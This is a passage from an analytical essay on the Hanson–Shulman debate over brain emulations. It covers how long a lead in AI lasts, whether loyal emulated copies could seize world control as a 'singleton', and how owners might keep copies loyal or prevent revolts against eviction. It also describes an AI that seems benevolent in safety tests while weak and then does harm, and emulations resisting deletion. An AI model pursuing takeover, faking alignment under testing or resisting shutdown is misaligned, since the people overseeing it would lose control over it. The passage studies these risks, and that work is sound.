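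There are also recent measurements of leads in AI, though they come from companies that sell access to their models. Researchers often compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open-weight model's score to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

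Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Barry found a larger gap for hacking and other cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* reported a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

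The nearest competitors are probably closer than this. Mozilla reproduced a 1 September ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which closed models held the top four places, so a leading company's closest rivals were other closed-model companies. But Raschka pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. An emulation project that sold nothing would also give its rivals less to study, so it might keep a longer lead than these figures suggest, though it might also lose that lead if someone stole a single file.

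Even a lead of 93 days could be decisive with enough hardware. The million copies in the example would finish their thousandfold saving almost eight weeks before a rival started. But 3,000 copies would make the software only about 5% more efficient in that time, and about 22% more efficient in a full year, which is close to the longest lead Hanson could imagine.

Shulman's argument therefore doesn't need a longer lead than Hanson allowed, but it needs a great deal of hardware at the start. The ways of getting hardware that are most likely to stay secret provide the least of it. A government that took over much of a country's computing would alert every other government that something important had happened, though the others would still have to find out how to do it themselves.

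## Whether the copies would act together and take control

A project that keeps its lead for a few months has better software and a much larger workforce than anyone else, but that doesn't give it control of the world. Its rivals still have armies, and some have nuclear weapons. Its own workers are emulated people who may want different things. To take control, the copies would have to work towards one aim, and their research would have to produce something rivals could not resist.

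In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman argued that a project could choose a few experts who shared an ideology, then scan and copy them to get millions of workers who all started with the same aims. These workers could buy computers in several countries, lobby governments, and act in the physical world through machines or people they had coerced. Shulman thought copying made it easy to build a cartel with an "utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

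In Shulman's account, a state that controlled much of the world's computing hardware could scan only people who are intelligent, expert and loyal. Some copies would operate military robots and watch the population, making the state secure against rebellion, while the prospect of nuclear war would deter foreign attack as it does today. Other copies would do billions of person-years of research, build new infrastructure within days and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. The result would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level.

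A timeline of a few days is hard to believe, because faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete. Shulman suggested elsewhere in the comments that automated nanotechnology factories might double their capacity in less than a week, but his argument about software does not show that anyone could build them. With ordinary factories, the copies might have to wait a year for a weapon they designed in an afternoon.

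Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave a more careful version in an outline for a paper on AI arms races. Months of greatly accelerated research would put the leader many technological generations ahead, and they thought this would make it far more likely to be able to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely than a one-generation lead would. They noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so powerful states have trailed one another by years before, despite espionage. But the leader would have to build its new weapons before they could help, and a rival with working missiles could use them before then.

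### Keeping the copies loyal

Shulman's project can test copies exhaustively, even destructively, and examine their brain software directly, so it doesn't have to trust its templates. It saves the state of a copy that passes and regularly replaces working copies with fresh ones from that file, before their aims have time to drift. Earlier versions check whether any new skill or modification has changed a copy's motives.

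Hanson replied that a profit-seeking project would choose people who stayed sane as emulations and could earn high wages, and that such people were "unlikely to be pathologically loyal". He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. He also expected that learning how to modify human nature substantially would take some time.

Shulman thought the profit motive was "a big if" because he expected governments to take over any such firm. Even if governments left the chief executive alone, he or she would earn more from copies that could act as a cartel, and might scan close friends or family and test their loyalty afterwards. The copies would also know that only their cartel protected them from ruthless competition. They could settle disagreements by voting and enforce the result on one another.

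Twins are a weak comparison for copies, which share every memory up to the moment of copying. Ideologues are a better one, because factions often form among people who began with the same beliefs but disagree about how to apply them. Copies doing different jobs would have plenty of chances to disagree in the same way.

Bryan Caplan, an economist who debated emulations with Hanson in 2016, disputed the idea that profit would favour skill alone. On Econlib (2016) he argued that emulation makers would at first choose which brains to copy, and that self-interest would lead them to treat emulations as slaves and select docile personalities. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he saw no reason to expect all emulations to be slaves, and even less to expect them to be robot-like. Caplan's more basic complaint, which Hanson quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of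 Em*, was that everything depends on which people get emulated and that no standard academic theory settles this. Hanson did not think docility mattered much to most of his own forecasts, but it matters a great deal here, because docile copies could act together without caring about one another's cause if they all obeyed the same owner.

How far the copies drift depends on how the project uses its hardware. At human speed, the million copies in the earlier example need only 38 days to achieve their thousandfold saving, which leaves little time for their loyalties to change. The same hardware could instead start with a thousand copies running a thousand times as fast, but each would live through about a century in those 38 days. Since speed helps some research more than numbers do, the project would be tempted to run fewer, faster copies, even though these are the most likely to drift.

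Resetting the copies helps, but a researcher who is reset to last month's saved state loses everything learned since then, apart from whatever is in the notes. The project can save a new state after the learning, but then it has to test that state's loyalty too. It is also unclear how good the tests would be. Shulman and Armstrong warned that an AI system might seem benevolent in safety tests while it was weak, and do great harm once it had power. An emulated person could pretend as well, though a copy that cannot tell a staged situation from a real one would have to pretend all the time. Nobody understands the brain software well enough to read loyalty directly from it.

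### War or trade

Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful, as it always had. Shulman answered that self-interest protects outsiders mainly because the powerful can trade with them or tax them. He argued that this reason disappears once outsiders' labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive, though altruistic reasons would remain. He expected most leading powers to plan to disarm everyone else, and to kill only where necessary to stop others developing the same capabilities.

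He said that peace was still possible. An unstable arms race with a winner-take-all technology in sight could end well if states agreed to treaties backed by inspection, which he preferred, or if everyone trusted the leading developer's motives. But he thought that states with no material interest in peace would tend to be less peaceful, and that a state able to disarm all others safely would tend to do so.

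Hanson, who saw emulations as an ordinary cost-cutting technology, argued a week later in "Total Tech Wars" that people can frame any new technology as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. A group that expects one refuses to share or trade, which gives others reason to refuse too. He thought it far better for emulation firms to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another. He added that governments have often wasted money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

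In the same post, Hanson conceded that if one group made the last key breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it saw fit. If the group saw itself in a total war, he wrote, it might turn the breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. The breakthrough may well come after computers are that cheap, since the missing brain data now look like a bigger obstacle than the computers. The remaining dispute was over how the leading group would see its situation, which is a political question.

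Yudkowsky replied that expecting war can make it more likely only when progress falls between two extremes. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can pull far ahead, even by keeping secrets. If it comes in large enough jumps, someone gets the chance to take over no matter how much everyone shares. In between, one party dominates if the parties keep secrets, but none does if they share. He thought AI belonged in the second category. Emulation with plentiful hardware seems to fall in between, because a shared design would let every state with large server farms catch up quickly. If so, Hanson is right that expecting war makes it more likely, and Shulman has good reason to want a treaty.

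Shulman and Armstrong thought such a treaty would be worth more than nuclear arms control but harder to enforce. States can live with a new nuclear power, since deterrence has held so far, whereas merely developing AI that can greatly accelerate its own progress puts every state at risk. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not the rare materials and large specialised equipment that nuclear weapons require. A state that broke the treaty successfully might also be strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. An emulation project that needed millions of copies would occupy many computers that inspectors could look for, but gains in efficiency would make it easier to hide.

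### The Alices and the Bobs

In his follow-up post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman set the takeover aside and asked whether Hanson's peaceful scenario could work. In that scenario, firms make copies until wages barely cover the rent on the copies' hardware, and an emulation that can't pay loses its hardware. Each new skill would make this harsher, because firms would replace the old copies with copies of one newly trained emulation instead of retraining millions.

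Shulman imagined millions of programmers on one of Google's server farms, all copied from a template named Alice and specialised in one programming language. A better language appears, and copies of another emulation, Bob, already know it and work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them all. They could accept this or use politics and violence to get the capital they need to go on existing. The many other emulations who expect the same fate might join them.

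If the emulations revolt, the owners of capital, including the biological humans whom Hanson expected to live well from their investments, lose their wealth. Shulman pointed out that the capacity for violence often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership. He had said earlier that most genocides of the past century involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority, and humans would become such a minority. If instead the owners can control emulations so well that whole lineages regularly submit to deletion, someone could use a controlled population to create a singleton.

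Hanson rejected the second half in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". People with an ordinary range of personalities, living in poor cultures, have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly, and the vast majority of those cultures were not totalitarian. Lenders of hardware might have to promise emulations some minimum retirement, perhaps endless life in a cheap, slow virtual reality. Where they could avoid such promises, he suggested six other ways to prevent revolts:

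- fit the hardware with devices that can locate and disable an emulation's body when it is due for repossession;
- introduce better versions slowly, so that rebels find it hard to coordinate;
- avoid housing copies that will become obsolete together on neighbouring machines;
- prefer groups of copies with several kinds of training, so that the group survives when one skill loses its value;
- train emulations with no history of revolt, even in simulated revolts;
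- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and do the evicting.

Several of these measures keep the emulations divided, which doesn't help an owner who wants millions of them to conquer the world together. Submitting to eviction also requires much less of an emulation than fighting for someone else's plan. So Shulman's inference from control over eviction to control over conquest doesn't hold in general. It does hold for the fifth measure, because a project that can run its workers through simulated revolts and keep only those who stay loyal could use them for either purpose.

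Shulman agreed that the six measures could sustain many kinds of society, including Hanson's, and took this to confirm that powerful methods of control would exist. He then asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use such methods to establish a global singleton. If such a project could succeed, Shulman saw no reason to put the chance below 1%.

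Hanson did not give the number Shulman had asked for. He answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and that neither seemed remotely enough to produce a totalitarian world. These comparisons understate what was on his own list, because no employer can put a thousand copies of an applicant through an uprising. Hanson also asked for the detailed model behind Shulman's fear. Without one, the fear seemed to him as paranoid as predicting that reduced internet privacy would make the United States totalitarian. Shulman said he had a model, covering the politics of emulation developers, the methods of control and the logistics of a singleton, but that explaining it would take a number of posts. He didn't explain it in that exchange.

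### Superorganisms

Two years later, Shulman made much of his argument about control in a paper on superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, copy that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A firm could also try thousands of teaching methods on copies and keep only the best graduate. Emulations that cared about their own survival would object to being deleted. At subsistence wages, emulations that didn't object could outbid them for hardware and would come to dominate an unregulated market.

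Shulman cited a survey of philosophers as evidence that some people might accept such a life. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledged that the question concerned a person's later self, not other copies living at the same time. Someone could also believe they would survive the machine and still refuse to be deleted every hour.

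He thought war would favour superorganisms even more. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies it could replace once it had built new hardware. If its hardware doubled every month, it would be back to full strength in a little over three months, provided enough industry survived to build the hardware.

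The same techniques could help keep the peace. Two states that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams of copies from both sides, running inside open-source software that protects them from tampering. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and regularly resetting them to a saved version would stop them from carrying home military secrets. This is Shulman's best answer to how states could check compliance with a treaty, but it requires each state to trust the inspectors' software more than it trusts the other state.

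Shulman concluded that emulations could make a singleton easier to form, whether by conquest or by agreement. That would raise the risk of a world government with terrible values and lower the risks of unrestrained competition. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom listed dangerous arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space among the problems a singleton could avoid. He also listed one state using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else, which is how Shulman's state project might go wrong.

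In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that shared values have significant drawbacks and that groups can coordinate without them. Organisms and human organisations achieve strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. Copies that keep returning to one saved state would adapt poorly to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what separate copies have learned into one mind. Property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could even agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay. Superorganisms would still need property rights to protect them from theft by other lineages, and once those rights existed, applying them among copies of one person would take little extra effort. Hanson thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat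 larger than today's.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson granted that copies of one person have even stronger reasons to cooperate than families do. He expected firms and cities to guard against this, because nepotism would put the wrong workers in many jobs. Industrial economies had suppressed strong family clans for similar reasons.

These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over a varied economy, but they are much weaker for a single project in its first months. Such a project has one main task, so poor adaptation to other tasks hardly matters, and there are no other employers to limit its copies' influence. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, and no court could stop a state from launching the first strike in Shulman's example.

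Nobody has copied a person, so nobody knows how long two copies would put a shared aim ahead of their own interests, or whether a test could identify the copies that wouldn't. The first project with a working emulation could start to find out within a day by giving two copies different jobs for a year of experience at a thousand times human speed, then asking one to give up its hardware to the other. The project would have no comparable way to learn whether a few months of research could disarm a nuclear power, or whether other governments would intervene before the research was finished.
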